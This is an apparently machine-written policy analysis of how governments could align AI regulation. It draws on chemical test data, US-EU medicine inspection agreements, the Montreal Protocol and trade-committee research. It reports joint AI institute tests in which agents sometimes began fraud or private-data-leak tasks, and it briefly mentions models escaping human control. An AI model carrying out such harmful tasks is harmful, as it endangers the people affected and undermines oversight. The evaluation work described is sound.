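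The driverless rules suggest a related option. States A and B could adopt the same safety requirements but enforce them differently. Officials in State A would check compliance before release, while developers in State B would certify it themselves. A developer would then have one set of requirements to meet. But the two states would have a common regime only if State A accepted State B's self-certification as equivalent to its own licence, a step the 1998 car agreement leaves out.

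AI regulators must also choose between acting before manufacture and acting before marketing. A duty that applies during training covers models a company never releases, just as the American chemicals law covered substances companies never sold. It can catch dangers from internal use or theft, but it also makes developers prepare reports on models they later abandon. Two governments could agree on what a report should contain and still disagree about this trade-off.

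Common AI incident reports could run into the same confidentiality problem as the common chemicals notice. A report may contain a company's trade secrets and describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. Governments would probably do better to agree on what officials may pass to foreign regulators before each government writes its own secrecy rules. There is already less opportunity to agree first, because Illinois has listed the officials who may receive its reports and left out foreign ones.

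Governments can still coordinate early on some AI rules, such as those for audits. Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028, and neither the EU nor South Korea requires them yet. Governments could agree now on what auditors should check and what qualifications they need. If they wait until several countries have accredited their own auditors, each of those countries will have firms and officials who want to keep the national system.

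Licensing is a less open question, because China has reviewed public AI services before release since 2023, while American federal policy rules out using its voluntary framework to create a licence. These rules are new, but so was the American chemicals law when it blocked the OECD draft. A new statute can be almost as hard to change as an old one if the legislature does not want to reopen it. A transition period can give regulators and companies time to prepare, but it does not secure the votes needed to change the law.

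Negotiators can partly distinguish lock-in from a disagreement about aims by asking what each government would choose if it had no AI law. If State B would then adopt licensing, money and technical help might resolve the difference. If it would still reject licensing, the dispute resembles the one over crops, and negotiators would do better to look for a narrower agreement. Governments may not answer honestly, so their behaviour in areas where they have no law yet is better evidence.

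The speed of AI development limits how far any of these cases can serve as a model. A four-day test of whether a chemical slows algae growth measures much the same thing today as it did in 1982, but an AI test can become too easy within months, and developers may train models on its questions. The driverless rules took about seven years from framework to adoption. If the compute used for frontier training kept doubling every six months, as in the estimate Ansari cites, it would grow roughly 16,000-fold in that time, and a compute threshold negotiators fixed at the start would be badly out of date by the end.

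Early coordination on AI should therefore focus on things that change slowly, such as record-keeping, inspectors' access and the procedure for replacing an old test. The driverless rules partly do this by requiring manufacturers to present evidence that their system is safe, which allows for new kinds of evidence as the technology changes. Urpelainen's warning about choosing a poor rule too early applies more strongly to AI than to chemicals, because regulators have had less time to compare approaches to AI.

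Lock-in may also protect agreements less in AI. A chemical company that has built a laboratory to OECD standards loses money if its government abandons them. An AI developer can rewrite a testing procedure in days, and a US president can revoke an executive order before anyone has invested much in following it. Governments that coordinate early on AI would probably still need inspections and penalties, at least until agencies and companies had invested enough in the common rules to make leaving them expensive.

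## Can governments accept each other's tests instead of sharing one law?

Governments can accept each other's tests while keeping different laws, as OECD members do with chemical test data. Government AI institutes have begun to agree on how to test models, but that work does not oblige regulators to accept one another's results. Even if regulators accepted all of them, part of the gap between their starting rules would remain, because State A could still refuse a release that State B allows.

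Mutual recognition of tests has four links:

1. The governments share a test method, or accept that their different methods are good enough.
2. Each government satisfies itself that the other's testers are competent.
3. Each regulator accepts the results without repeating the tests.
4. Each regulator then applies its own law to those results.

The chemicals arrangement covers the first three links and leaves the fourth to each government. The 1998 global vehicle agreement covers only the first, because its members can share technical requirements without accepting each other's approvals. If State A agrees with State B about the method but doubts State B's laboratories, it will want to repeat the tests.

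### The US–EU agreement of 1998

In the 1990s, the United States and the EU negotiated over which of each other's product tests they could accept. They began with eleven proposed sectors and ended with six, according to *Mutual Recognition and Standard-Setting* (Egan, 2000). The six were medicines, medical devices, electrical safety, telecommunications equipment, recreational boats and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another).

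The agreement covered testing and certification but left each side's product standards unchanged. An American laboratory could test a telephone for the European market, but the telephone still had to meet European rules.

The EU would not accept American certificates unless the US government vouched for the laboratories that issued them. The US had no general system for doing so, and the Commerce Department had to ask its standards institute, NIST, to create one. Recognition therefore required adjustment too, although neither side had to rewrite its product standards.

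Egan found that the talks went fairly easily for boats, which the two sides regulated similarly, and badly for medicines. After 1998, recognition worked best for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. The parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned.

The dispute over medicines concerned factory inspections, in which regulators check for good manufacturing practice, a set of rules meant to ensure that every batch is made properly. In autumn 1996, the talks stalled over how to define good manufacturing practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not want foreign regulators to decide questions of American safety, and it worried about inspectors from countries that might join the EU later. The Europeans wanted one package covering all the sectors, so the dispute also threatened agreement on the other five.

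The FDA became more willing to compromise when Congress pressed it to reform and its budget for foreign inspections tightened. The final deal included exchanges of inspectors to build confidence. But the two sides never fully implemented the part on medicines, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

### How the regulators came to trust each other's inspections

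Talks on reviving the arrangement began around 2014. By March 2017, the FDA had observed 14 audits of European inspectorates, according to BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other's GMP Inspections*. In one, Norway and the UK audited Sweden. The auditors followed inspectors into factories and used a list of 78 indicators.

Under the amended text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU makes an "equivalence assessment" of the FDA, while the FDA makes a "capability assessment" of each European authority. The FDA does not require an authority to have identical procedures to its own to be considered capable.

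| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The US and the EU sign the original agreement |
| June 2017 | The EU confirms that the FDA can carry out equivalent inspections |
| 1 November 2017 | Recognition begins, with seven of the EU's present members approved by the FDA |
| 11 July 2019 | The FDA approves the 27th, Slovakia |
| 30 May 2023 | Recognition begins for veterinary medicines, with 16 EU members approved |
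| 29 May 2026 | The FDA finishes assessing the EU's veterinary authorities |

Recognition of inspections began 19 years after the original agreement was signed and took almost two more years to reach every member state. Egan wrote too early to explain the whole delay, but the FDA's early doubts about European inspectors fit with its later decision to assess each authority separately.

One of the main benefits for companies began only in July 2019. Since then, EU importers have not had to repeat quality checks on human medicines made and checked in the United States, as long as each batch has a manufacturer's certificate.

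The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines made from human plasma. Either side can inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, and each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine for sale. However, EMA reports that since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the EU and the US, case by case. The FDA also has agreements with Switzerland and the UK, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

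### The AI equivalents

Joint testing is the AI work closest to the chemicals arrangement. Governments do this testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member, so the network has not tested whether Chinese and American officials would trust each other's results.

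At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members agreed on some general principles, including that evaluators should explain their methods and report uncertainty. They did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said its AI testing centre, CAISI, would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

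The network completed its first guidance document in July. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) explains how outside evaluators should choose, run and document automated tests, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps people with a task, or how to interpret results. It leaves most questions about testing agents (AI systems that use tools and act over many steps) to other guides. State A would probably want evidence on all of these before licensing a powerful model. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

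Under a G7 reporting framework, hosted by the OECD since 2025, developers voluntarily answer the same questions about how they manage risk. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported, so a regulator that wanted an independent test would still have to arrange one.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. NIST and Singapore published one in 2023 for their voluntary AI frameworks. A developer can use a crosswalk to see which documents it can reuse. Faveri and colleagues recommend crosswalks for finding gaps and overlaps between national systems. But a crosswalk can match two requirements for "adversarial testing" even if one country's testers work for an afternoon and the other's for a month.

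The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification in 2023. An international body would check whether each country's AI regulation met agreed minimum standards, and countries would restrict trade in AI products with places that failed. The FDA's assessments of European authorities are a working example of one part of this idea, since the FDA judged the regulators and not each factory. But the FDA made those judgements itself and did not have to trust an international body. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, instead proposes certificates for individual AI systems and "governance passports", which are auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model.

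| Arrangement | Test method | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical test data | Shared | Each government monitors its own laboratories | Members must accept it |
| US–EU medicine inspections | Different procedures allowed | Each side assesses the other's authorities | Normally accepted |
| Network of AI institutes | Partly shared | No formal assessment | No duty to accept it |
| G7 reporting framework | Common questions, no common test | Developers describe themselves | No duty to accept it |
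| Crosswalks | Requirements matched on paper | Not covered | Not covered |
| Jurisdictional certification (proposed) | Minimum standards for regulation | An international body assesses regulators | Certified countries keep access to trade |

### What the joint tests found

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model's scores still differed by more than five percentage points across the institutes, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

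| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. After Singapore updated its result, the largest difference was 1.6 points.

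The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would invent answers. The institutes deliberately used different prompts. The American institute asked the model to reason first and spent more time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. There was no error to correct, and the American score stayed more than nine points above the British one.

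Suppose the reading scores had measured a dangerous capability, and State A refused a licence to any model that scored above 80. The model would have got a licence on the British or Singaporean result but not on the American one. If an agreement had named the test but not the prompting method, the outcome would have depended on which laboratory ran the test.

The second joint exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages and suffered from a lack of standard grading rules, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

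A third exercise that year tested agents. Nine of the network's members took part, but the United States did not. In one half of the exercise, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks involved requests to commit fraud, and others could lead the models to leak private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%.

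Those figures depend on who did the grading. The participants compared human graders with two AI judges, which disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time on average. For most languages, the AI judges were more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for details, the human graders failed it for starting, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

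Humans disagreed too, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Two governments could run the same test and report different results because they define harm differently. The exercise is better evidence about this problem than about the models, because the participants ran each model only once per language and translation errors broke some of the tools.

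### One evaluation file for two laws

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, enough compute that State A requires a licence and State B requires a published report. The developer hires a laboratory in State B that both governments recognize, and the laboratory prepares one evaluation file.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED), Canada's AI safety institute suggests that evaluators report the purpose and method of their tests, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and the developer. The file could therefore have a public part that the developer publishes in State B and a confidential annex of dangerous details that State A's officials also read.

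In an invented example, if the tests cost $2 million and each state's paperwork costs another $100,000, separate testing would cost $4.2 million and a shared file $2.2 million. If State A spent $200,000 repeating a tenth of the tests as a check, the total saving would fall from $2 million to $1.8 million. The saving would also be smaller if State A needed extra tests that State B did not. The developer could release the model sooner if the two sets of tests would otherwise have run one after the other.

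| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Same | Same |
| Who reads the file | Officials read all of it | The public reads the public part |
| Decision | Officials grant or refuse a licence | No official decision |
| Earliest release | After the licence | Once the report is public |
| If the results are unclear | Officials can demand more tests | The developer reports the uncertainty |

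The last row could affect many models. In an example from ISED, a model succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If State A's limit were 85%, its officials could not be confident that the model was below it. They might ask for several hundred more tasks before deciding. In State B, the developer could publish the same interval and release the model that day.

A shared file also goes out of date. If the developer gives the model new tools or trains it further, the old results may no longer describe what it can do. The two states would need to agree on which changes require new tests, or the developer would soon have to prepare separate files again.

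### Can developers shop for the weakest tester?

If developers can choose among recognized laboratories, they have a reason to pick the most lenient one, which encourages laboratories that depend on developers' fees to be lenient. Under mutual recognition, one careless laboratory could give a developer access to every participating country.

The medicine agreement is a partial answer, because the FDA approved authorities one by one and could approve them for only some products. In an archived list, *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, the FDA recognizes Malta's authority but excludes sterile drugs and several other kinds. The agreement also provides for reassessment. Similarly, State A could accept a laboratory's results on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons, and could repeat some of the laboratory's tests without warning.

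This shows that regulators can choose which testers to recognize, but not how well the method would work for AI, where governments have little experience judging testers. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't give governments that experience, because the companies chose them. Regulators would have to watch the evaluators at work, as the FDA did, and many governments don't have the staff to do so.

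### Can a result survive a change of prompt?

A change of prompt can move a score on the reading test by almost ten points, but some results were steadier in the other half of the 2025 exercise, on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two models on the same hacking tasks and then varied the settings. Changing a single prompt or tool made no significant difference to the success rate. Letting the models produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 2.5 million led to almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other.

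The exercise covered only two models and a few variations, so regulators cannot use it to decide which settings they may safely ignore. Faults in the test environment also appeared in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could have solved these tasks another way, so the tests may have underestimated their abilities.

NAAIMES addresses this by separating the grading of answers from the prompts that produce them. Graders should always use the same criteria. Prompts can differ between models if the aim is to measure the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to reveal another's abilities. For a licence, State A would probably care most about the highest score a competent tester could get, since criminals will also look for good prompts. The two states could therefore require each laboratory to record every prompt it tried, and base the decision on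 the best valid result instead of the average.

### What if the tests are secret?

Governments have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A set of questions about making weapons could help someone make them, and a published test can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being more capable. ISED recommends withholding such material from the public but allows evaluators to share some of it with vetted governments. That would be enough for the shared file if State A counted as a trusted recipient.

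American practice suggests that foreign regulators may not always get that access. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release the document or the measures it uses (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A foreign regulator who could not see the measures or the classified tests would have to take the results on trust.

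Edwards also reports that CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If they succeed, State B could perhaps run State A's secret questions on a model without seeing them.

Until then, governments can each test the same model. Microsoft has agreed to give its models to both the American and British institutes before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Testing twice loses much of the saving from a shared file, but each government can keep its test questions secret and compare its conclusions with the other's.

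## Do stages, payments and minimum rules make agreement easier?

Even if State A and State B accept each other's safety tests, State A still requires a licence and State B requires only a report. Governments that want to bring their laws closer together can change them in stages, agree on minimum rules, compensate the party that has to change most, or leave some questions to a standing committee. They can also write a vaguer treaty, which is often the quickest way to get states to sign.

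### Changing the law in stages

In the two-country model, a country's adjustment cost rises with the square of the distance it moves, so splitting a move into two shorter ones lowers the total. The drawback is that part of the difference between the countries' rules lasts longer.

Suppose the gap is 8, the adjustment weight θ is 1, coordination is free and the cost of difference is proportional to the gap. If the countries move to one rule at once, each moves four units, at a cost of 8 in the first period and nothing in the second. If they take two equal steps, each country's first-period costs are 2 for moving two units and 4 for the remaining gap. In the second period, each moves the last two units at a cost of 2.

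| Each country's cost | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at once | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Two equal steps | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Three units, then one | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| No change | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The total cost is 8 whether the countries move at once or in two equal steps. But a government that looks only one period ahead gains nothing from moving at once, because leaving the laws alone also costs 8 in that period. It would save 2 by taking the first of two steps. In the second period, closing the gap costs 2 and leaving it open costs 4, so an equally short-sighted successor would have reason to take the second step.

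If each country moves three units first and one unit later, instead of in equal steps, the total burden falls to 7 because most of the difference disappears early. Under the dynamics that Crettez and colleagues derive for countries acting separately, countries without an agreement would take four periods to reach one rule and would each bear a burden of 14.

These figures come from the model, not from observations of governments, and they depend on the cost of adjustment rising steeply with the size of the change. If each change in the law cost a flat 5, whatever its size, moving all at once would cost each country 5 in total, and moving in two steps would cost 14. A licensing agency may be closer to this case because it has large fixed expenses.

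A staged agreement also gives each party a reason to do less than it promised. If State B moves one unit in the first period instead of two, its cost falls from 6 to 5.5, while State A's rises to 7. The parties therefore need a way to check that each has completed the first stage before they begin the second.

State B could start by requiring developers to notify its officials two months before a release, then, three years later, give those officials the power to refuse releases. The officials would gain experience with notifications in the meantime. But State A would have to accept that State B could not stop a dangerous model during those three years.

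### Timetables in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, is probably the best-known example of staged international rules. Governments adopted it in 1987, and it took effect in 1989, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). It controls the production, trade and consumption of named chemicals, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

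*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab, 2020) quotes the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs as an example of precise treaty language. After an initial limit for 1991–92, a country's production and consumption could not exceed 25% of their 1986 levels from 1994. Both had to stop from 1996. Developing countries had later deadlines, so richer countries could start without waiting for poorer ones, and poorer countries could join without promising an immediate change they could not afford.

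Governments also added substances to the Protocol in stages. In 2016, they adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. These chemicals replaced many of the older ones and do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Vietnam, which joined the Protocol in 1994 and ratified the amendment in 2019, has ended its consumption of CFCs and is still reducing HFCs, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls.

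A timetable is much easier to write for a chemical than for an AI safety duty, because a tonne of a given CFC is the same substance in every country. Officials can measure how much a factory makes, issue import quotas and inspect shipments at a port. They can compare this year's total with the 1986 total, so everybody knows what a 75% cut means.

A duty to test a model adequately or protect it from theft can't be measured in units, as CFC production can. Negotiators could limit CFC production to 25% of today's level, but they could not do the same for the risk of a model escaping human control. Developers can also copy a model's weights and send them abroad without passing through customs. Training compute and AI chips are easier to count, so a treaty could limit those in stages, but a regulator could not learn from a chip count whether anyone had tested the resulting model properly.

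Measurement of chemicals is also imperfect. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a discrepancy between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, an industrial gas, and the amounts implied by atmospheric monitoring. Scientists could detect that discrepancy because the gas ends up in air that anyone can sample, but regulators have no comparable way to discover that an AI developer has skipped a safety test.

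AI law can still phase in duties by date instead of by quantity, as Illinois does by requiring audits later than most of its other duties. A treaty could require incident reports from one date, outside audits from a later date and licences for the most dangerous models from a third. Unlike a CFC quota, each duty would need its own definition of compliance.

### Minimum rules

A minimum rule sets a standard that every party must meet but may exceed. State A can keep its stricter law, so State B doesn't have to persuade State A to give anything up.

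Minimum rules also avoid part of the disadvantage of uniform rules. In *Interjurisdictional Linkages and the Scope for Interventionist Legal Harmonization*, Baniak and Grajzl (2010) compare separately chosen laws with a single common standard, and treat the standard's poor fit with local conditions as the main drawback of imposing it. A country with several frontier developers may need a large regulator, while a country that only uses foreign models may not. Under a minimum rule, both could require the same incident report but otherwise regulate differently.

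The EU took this approach in the 1980s, when it began to write directives that set only "essential requirements" and left the rest to member states. Earlier directives were so detailed that they worked almost like a single law, according to Crettez and colleagues. They argue from a model that setting only essential requirements is not necessarily an inefficient way to bring laws together, but they do not measure what the directives achieved.

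The weakness of a minimum rule is that only the parties below it have to adjust. Suppose State A's law is at 8 on a scale of strictness and State B's is at 0, with the same costs as before. A minimum of 2 would cost State B 2 in adjustment and 6 for the remaining gap, the same total of 8 as it has now. State B would refuse any higher minimum. With a minimum of 2, State A's cost would fall from 8 to 6 without any change to its law.

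Negotiators can always find a minimum that everyone accepts by setting it at or below the weakest existing law, but then no party has to change its law. A higher minimum narrows the gap between the weakest and strictest laws, but the gap can grow again because stricter parties can keep adding duties.

A minimum also works poorly when rules differ in kind. If negotiators agreed to require at least a published report, State A would have to add one, because its licence applications can be confidential. State B would not have to change anything. The two laws would be more alike, but still only State A could prevent a release.

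Minimum rules may be most useful where one government's strict rules push a problem onto its neighbours. Baniak and Grajzl cite research on asylum law by Monheim-Helstroffer and Obidzinski, who studied countries whose tighter rules send more refugees next door, and compared fixed common standards with flexible minimum ones. If licensing in State A led developers to move dangerous work to State B, a minimum standard for security and testing would limit the requirements they could avoid by moving, though it might not remove every reason to move.

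### Paying for the change

A payment can make a higher minimum acceptable. If the minimum in the example rose to 3, State B's cost would rise by 1.5 to 9.5, and State A's would fall by 3 to 5. If State A then paid 2 to State B, both would be better off than under their present laws.

State A might still prefer a minimum of 2 with no payment, which would cost it 6, to the higher minimum with the payment, which would cost it 7. It would have a reason to pay more only if it valued the extra safety itself, for example because an AI system released in State B could harm people in State A. The model leaves out that benefit, but it is likely to be the main reason for paying another country to regulate AI.

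The Montreal Protocol has a permanent Multilateral Fund that pays developing countries for work such as replacing equipment, training refrigeration technicians and strengthening the agencies that enforce the rules. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Fund had approved first-stage plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries for HFCs alone, and almost all parties had met their initial HFC targets.

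Payments may have helped, but this record doesn't isolate their effect. The countries that received money also had more time, and manufacturers were developing replacements for the banned chemicals. A country might have met an early target even without help because the first cut was easy.

The Fund's latest budget shows how such a system can weaken. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's technical panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus and EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is a little over half the panel's lowest estimate and 28% less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026. Countries that accepted deadlines expecting help could now reasonably ask for more time.

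The panel's role is still worth copying because an independent estimate makes it harder for State B to exaggerate its costs, even if donors then decide to pay less.

An AI fund could pay for staff at a safety institute, secure computers for testing or a system for receiving incident reports. The fund could check fairly easily whether a government had hired the staff, but not whether the government used them to enforce the law. Money also would not settle the objection of a government that opposes licensing on principle.

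### Linking AI to other issues

Governments can also compensate one another by negotiating over two subjects at once. Suppose a common licensing law would leave State A 3 units better off and State B 2 units worse off, while easier access to advanced chips would leave State B 4 units better off and State A 2 units worse off. Each government would reject the proposal that left it worse off if that proposal were offered alone. If they adopted both, State A would gain 1 unit and State B would gain 2.

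The EU and Japan made a bargain of this sort in their trade agreement, which took effect in 2019. *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation* (Biffi, 2025) describes how Japan opened its farm market in return for the EU's promise to remove a 10% tariff on cars. Japan's farm lobby opposed the agreement, but the country's carmakers and main industrial lobby welcomed the concession on cars.

Urpelainen concludes that, like delegating to a committee, linking issues is safe for both sides in two-party talks but can leave everyone worse off when many governments negotiate, because rival groups can each offer their own package.

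Linkage can also be a threat, such as a trade restriction on countries that break a safety agreement. Urpelainen's analysis suggests that such sanctions strengthen enforcement but also help powerful states impose terms that suit themselves. Weaker states may then refuse to negotiate. This may explain why governments usually enforce agreements on shared problems by reducing their own cooperation instead of imposing trade sanctions. A threat to withhold AI chips might similarly make a few close partners comply but lead other countries not to join.

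A dispute over one subject could also hold up the rest. In the 1998 US–EU agreement, a disagreement over medicine inspections threatened the other five sectors. If licensing and chips are in one package, a dispute over chips could delay safety rules that both governments already accept.

### Committees that keep negotiating

Governments sometimes sign a treaty with important questions unresolved and create a committee to settle them. Biffi calls this deferred contracting. The theory is that a parliament or lobby group can block a treaty before ratification but finds it harder to block a series of technical decisions afterwards.

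Biffi tested whether trade agreements with more of these arrangements bring product rules closer together, using data on 90 countries from 1995 to 2020 (the EU counts as one). A UN database records how many rules each country has in each of 96 product families, such as cereals or machinery. The rules cover technical requirements, food and plant safety, and inspections before shipping. Biffi condensed each country's 96 counts into a single score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. The regulatory distance between two countries is the difference between their scores, scaled from 0 to 1.

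The study then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in two groups over the same period. The first group consisted of pairs of countries that had signed agreements scoring above average on an 18-item index of committees, consultations and related arrangements. If, for example, the average distance fell from 0.40 to 0.36 in this group and from 0.40 to 0.38 in the other, the extra fall of 0.02 would be the estimated effect of signing such an agreement. Biffi weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar histories over the previous four years in regulatory distance, economic size, democracy and trade complaints.

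Agreements with more of these arrangements reduced regulatory distance by about 5% over six years, compared with other trade agreements. The effect became statistically significant only in the third year after signature. Compared with no agreement, the reduction was up to 8% for agreements with many of them and up to 4% for those with few. Raising a complaint in the World Trade Organization's committees did not bring countries' rules closer.

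Five percent in six years is a modest effect. The measure also counts rules without comparing their content, so two countries with ten toy safety rules each would look alike even if no toy could satisfy both sets. Governments that already plan to align their rules may also create more committees, and the weighting may not fully correct for this. The paper is a conference draft and gives the number of country pairs as 90, 190 and 283 in different places. It is reasonable evidence that committees help, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

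The EU–Japan agreement's food safety committee shows how such a committee works. Japan approved farm products from each EU country separately, even when the same EU rules applied to all of them. The treaty said only that an importing party "should" treat the other's whole territory consistently. EU officials raised the matter at the committee's first meeting in October 2019 and repeatedly after that. Japan, meanwhile, pressed the EU to lift its restrictions on food from the area around the Fukushima nuclear plant, which released radiation in a 2011 accident.

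The EU lifted those restrictions in 2023. Japan made progress on approving some European beef and eased its bird flu import bans, but had not fully simplified its approvals. Both subjects were on the committee's agenda for at least three years, but Biffi cautions that it would be speculative to say the two sides traded one for the other.

Japanese officials could change these approvals without a vote in parliament, which limits how far the example applies to AI. A committee could revise a reporting form or replace an outdated test if each government's regulator had the power to adopt the change. It could also recommend a new compute threshold to the European Commission, but it could not enact a licensing law for State B.

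Committee members also have to agree with each other. The Montreal Protocol's members have long decided by consensus, but in July 2026 UNEP, the UN's environment programme, recorded that a contested seat on the Implementation Committee might force the first vote in the treaty's 40-year history.

Biffi argues that committees work because campaign groups tend to turn to other negotiations after ratification, while companies that want easier trade stay involved. An AI committee could similarly end up hearing mostly from developers, and could align rules by loosening them rather than strengthening safety. Publishing its agendas and drafts would reduce that risk, but would also bring back some of the opposition the committee was meant to avoid.

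### More signatures or stronger duties?

Vague wording lets governments sign without agreeing on what they have promised. Kassab modeled when vagueness increases membership in an environmental treaty. In the model, a moderator chooses how precise the treaty will be, and each government then weighs its preferred policy against its reputation for cooperating. Governments differ in institutional capacity, meaning how much they achieve with a given effort, and none knows another's capacity exactly.

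When a treaty is completely vague, every government in the model does what it would have done anyway. More precise wording moves governments towards the cooperative policy because others can see who falls short. But if a government with average capacity cares equally about its reputation and its own preferred policy, even perfect precision moves it only halfway to the cooperative one.

Suppose ten such governments would each make 1 unit of effort without a treaty, and the cooperative policy for each member, in units of effort, equals the number of members. If all ten sign a completely vague treaty, their total effort is still 10. If only five sign a precise one, each member makes 3 units, halfway between 1 and 5. The five outsiders still make 1 unit each, so the total is 20, twice as much as under the vague treaty. The membership figures here are invented for illustration, whereas Kassab's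 model determines them from the governments' capacities.

Kassab finds that precise wording can attract more members than vague wording when most governments have similar capacities, because each expects that by joining, it will help hold many others to a higher standard. When capacities are evenly spread from low to high, precise wording reduces membership. A precise AI treaty might therefore work better among governments with comparable regulators than among all countries at once.

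Kassab's data show that richer countries were more likely to join two environmental treaties, the Kyoto Protocol and the Rotterdam Convention. The data do not measure how vague either treaty was, so they do not test these predictions.

The Paris Agreement on climate change lets governments choose their own targets. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new national plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that month's climate talks. The draft puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if governments carry out their current plans in full, down from over 4°C in some projections made before the agreement. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. So its flexible design has brought wide participation and probably some progress, but not plans that meet that goal.

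The Montreal Protocol combined nearly worldwide membership with exact limits, so governments don't always have to choose between the two. It made the limits easier to accept by giving countries different deadlines and paying some of the costs.

An opt-out is more transparent than vague wording if a government has to declare which duty it rejects. Other parties then know what to expect and can press it to accept the duty later. But opt-outs can remove the most important part of an agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention may have lost that part by letting each party choose how to cover private companies. Even a treaty with a hundred members would do little about the most capable AI models if the countries where companies develop them had all opted out.

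The table matches each tool to the kind of starting gap it can reduce. Its entries for AI are inferences from the models and cases above.

| Tool | Gap it can reduce | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged change | Rules that differ in degree, where a large change costs much more than several small ones | Most of the cost is fixed, or a party stops after the first stage |
| Minimum rules | Weak or missing duties in some countries, where others want to keep stricter laws | The minimum only repeats existing law, or the dispute is over who may forbid a release |
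| Payments | Missing staff, equipment or agencies | Donors pay too little, or a government objects on principle |
| Linked issues | Conflicting interests, where each side wants something the other can give | A dispute over one issue blocks the rest, or rival groups compete |
| Standing committees | Differences in test methods, forms and procedures that officials can change themselves | The change needs a new law, or members cannot agree |
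| Vague wording and opt-outs | None directly, though they can bring more governments into later talks | Governments treat signature as the end of the process |

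## How do current AI talks and treaty proposals handle different rules?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but neither promised to change its rules for developers. Several treaty proposals by researchers would go much further by limiting or licensing the training of large models in every member country.

### What the two governments announced

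American and Chinese officials discussed AI at trade talks shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as candid and constructive. After the visit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The texts also differ on when the next exchange will take place. The American text promises it "by November", which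 allows for an earlier meeting, while the Chinese text promises it "in November".

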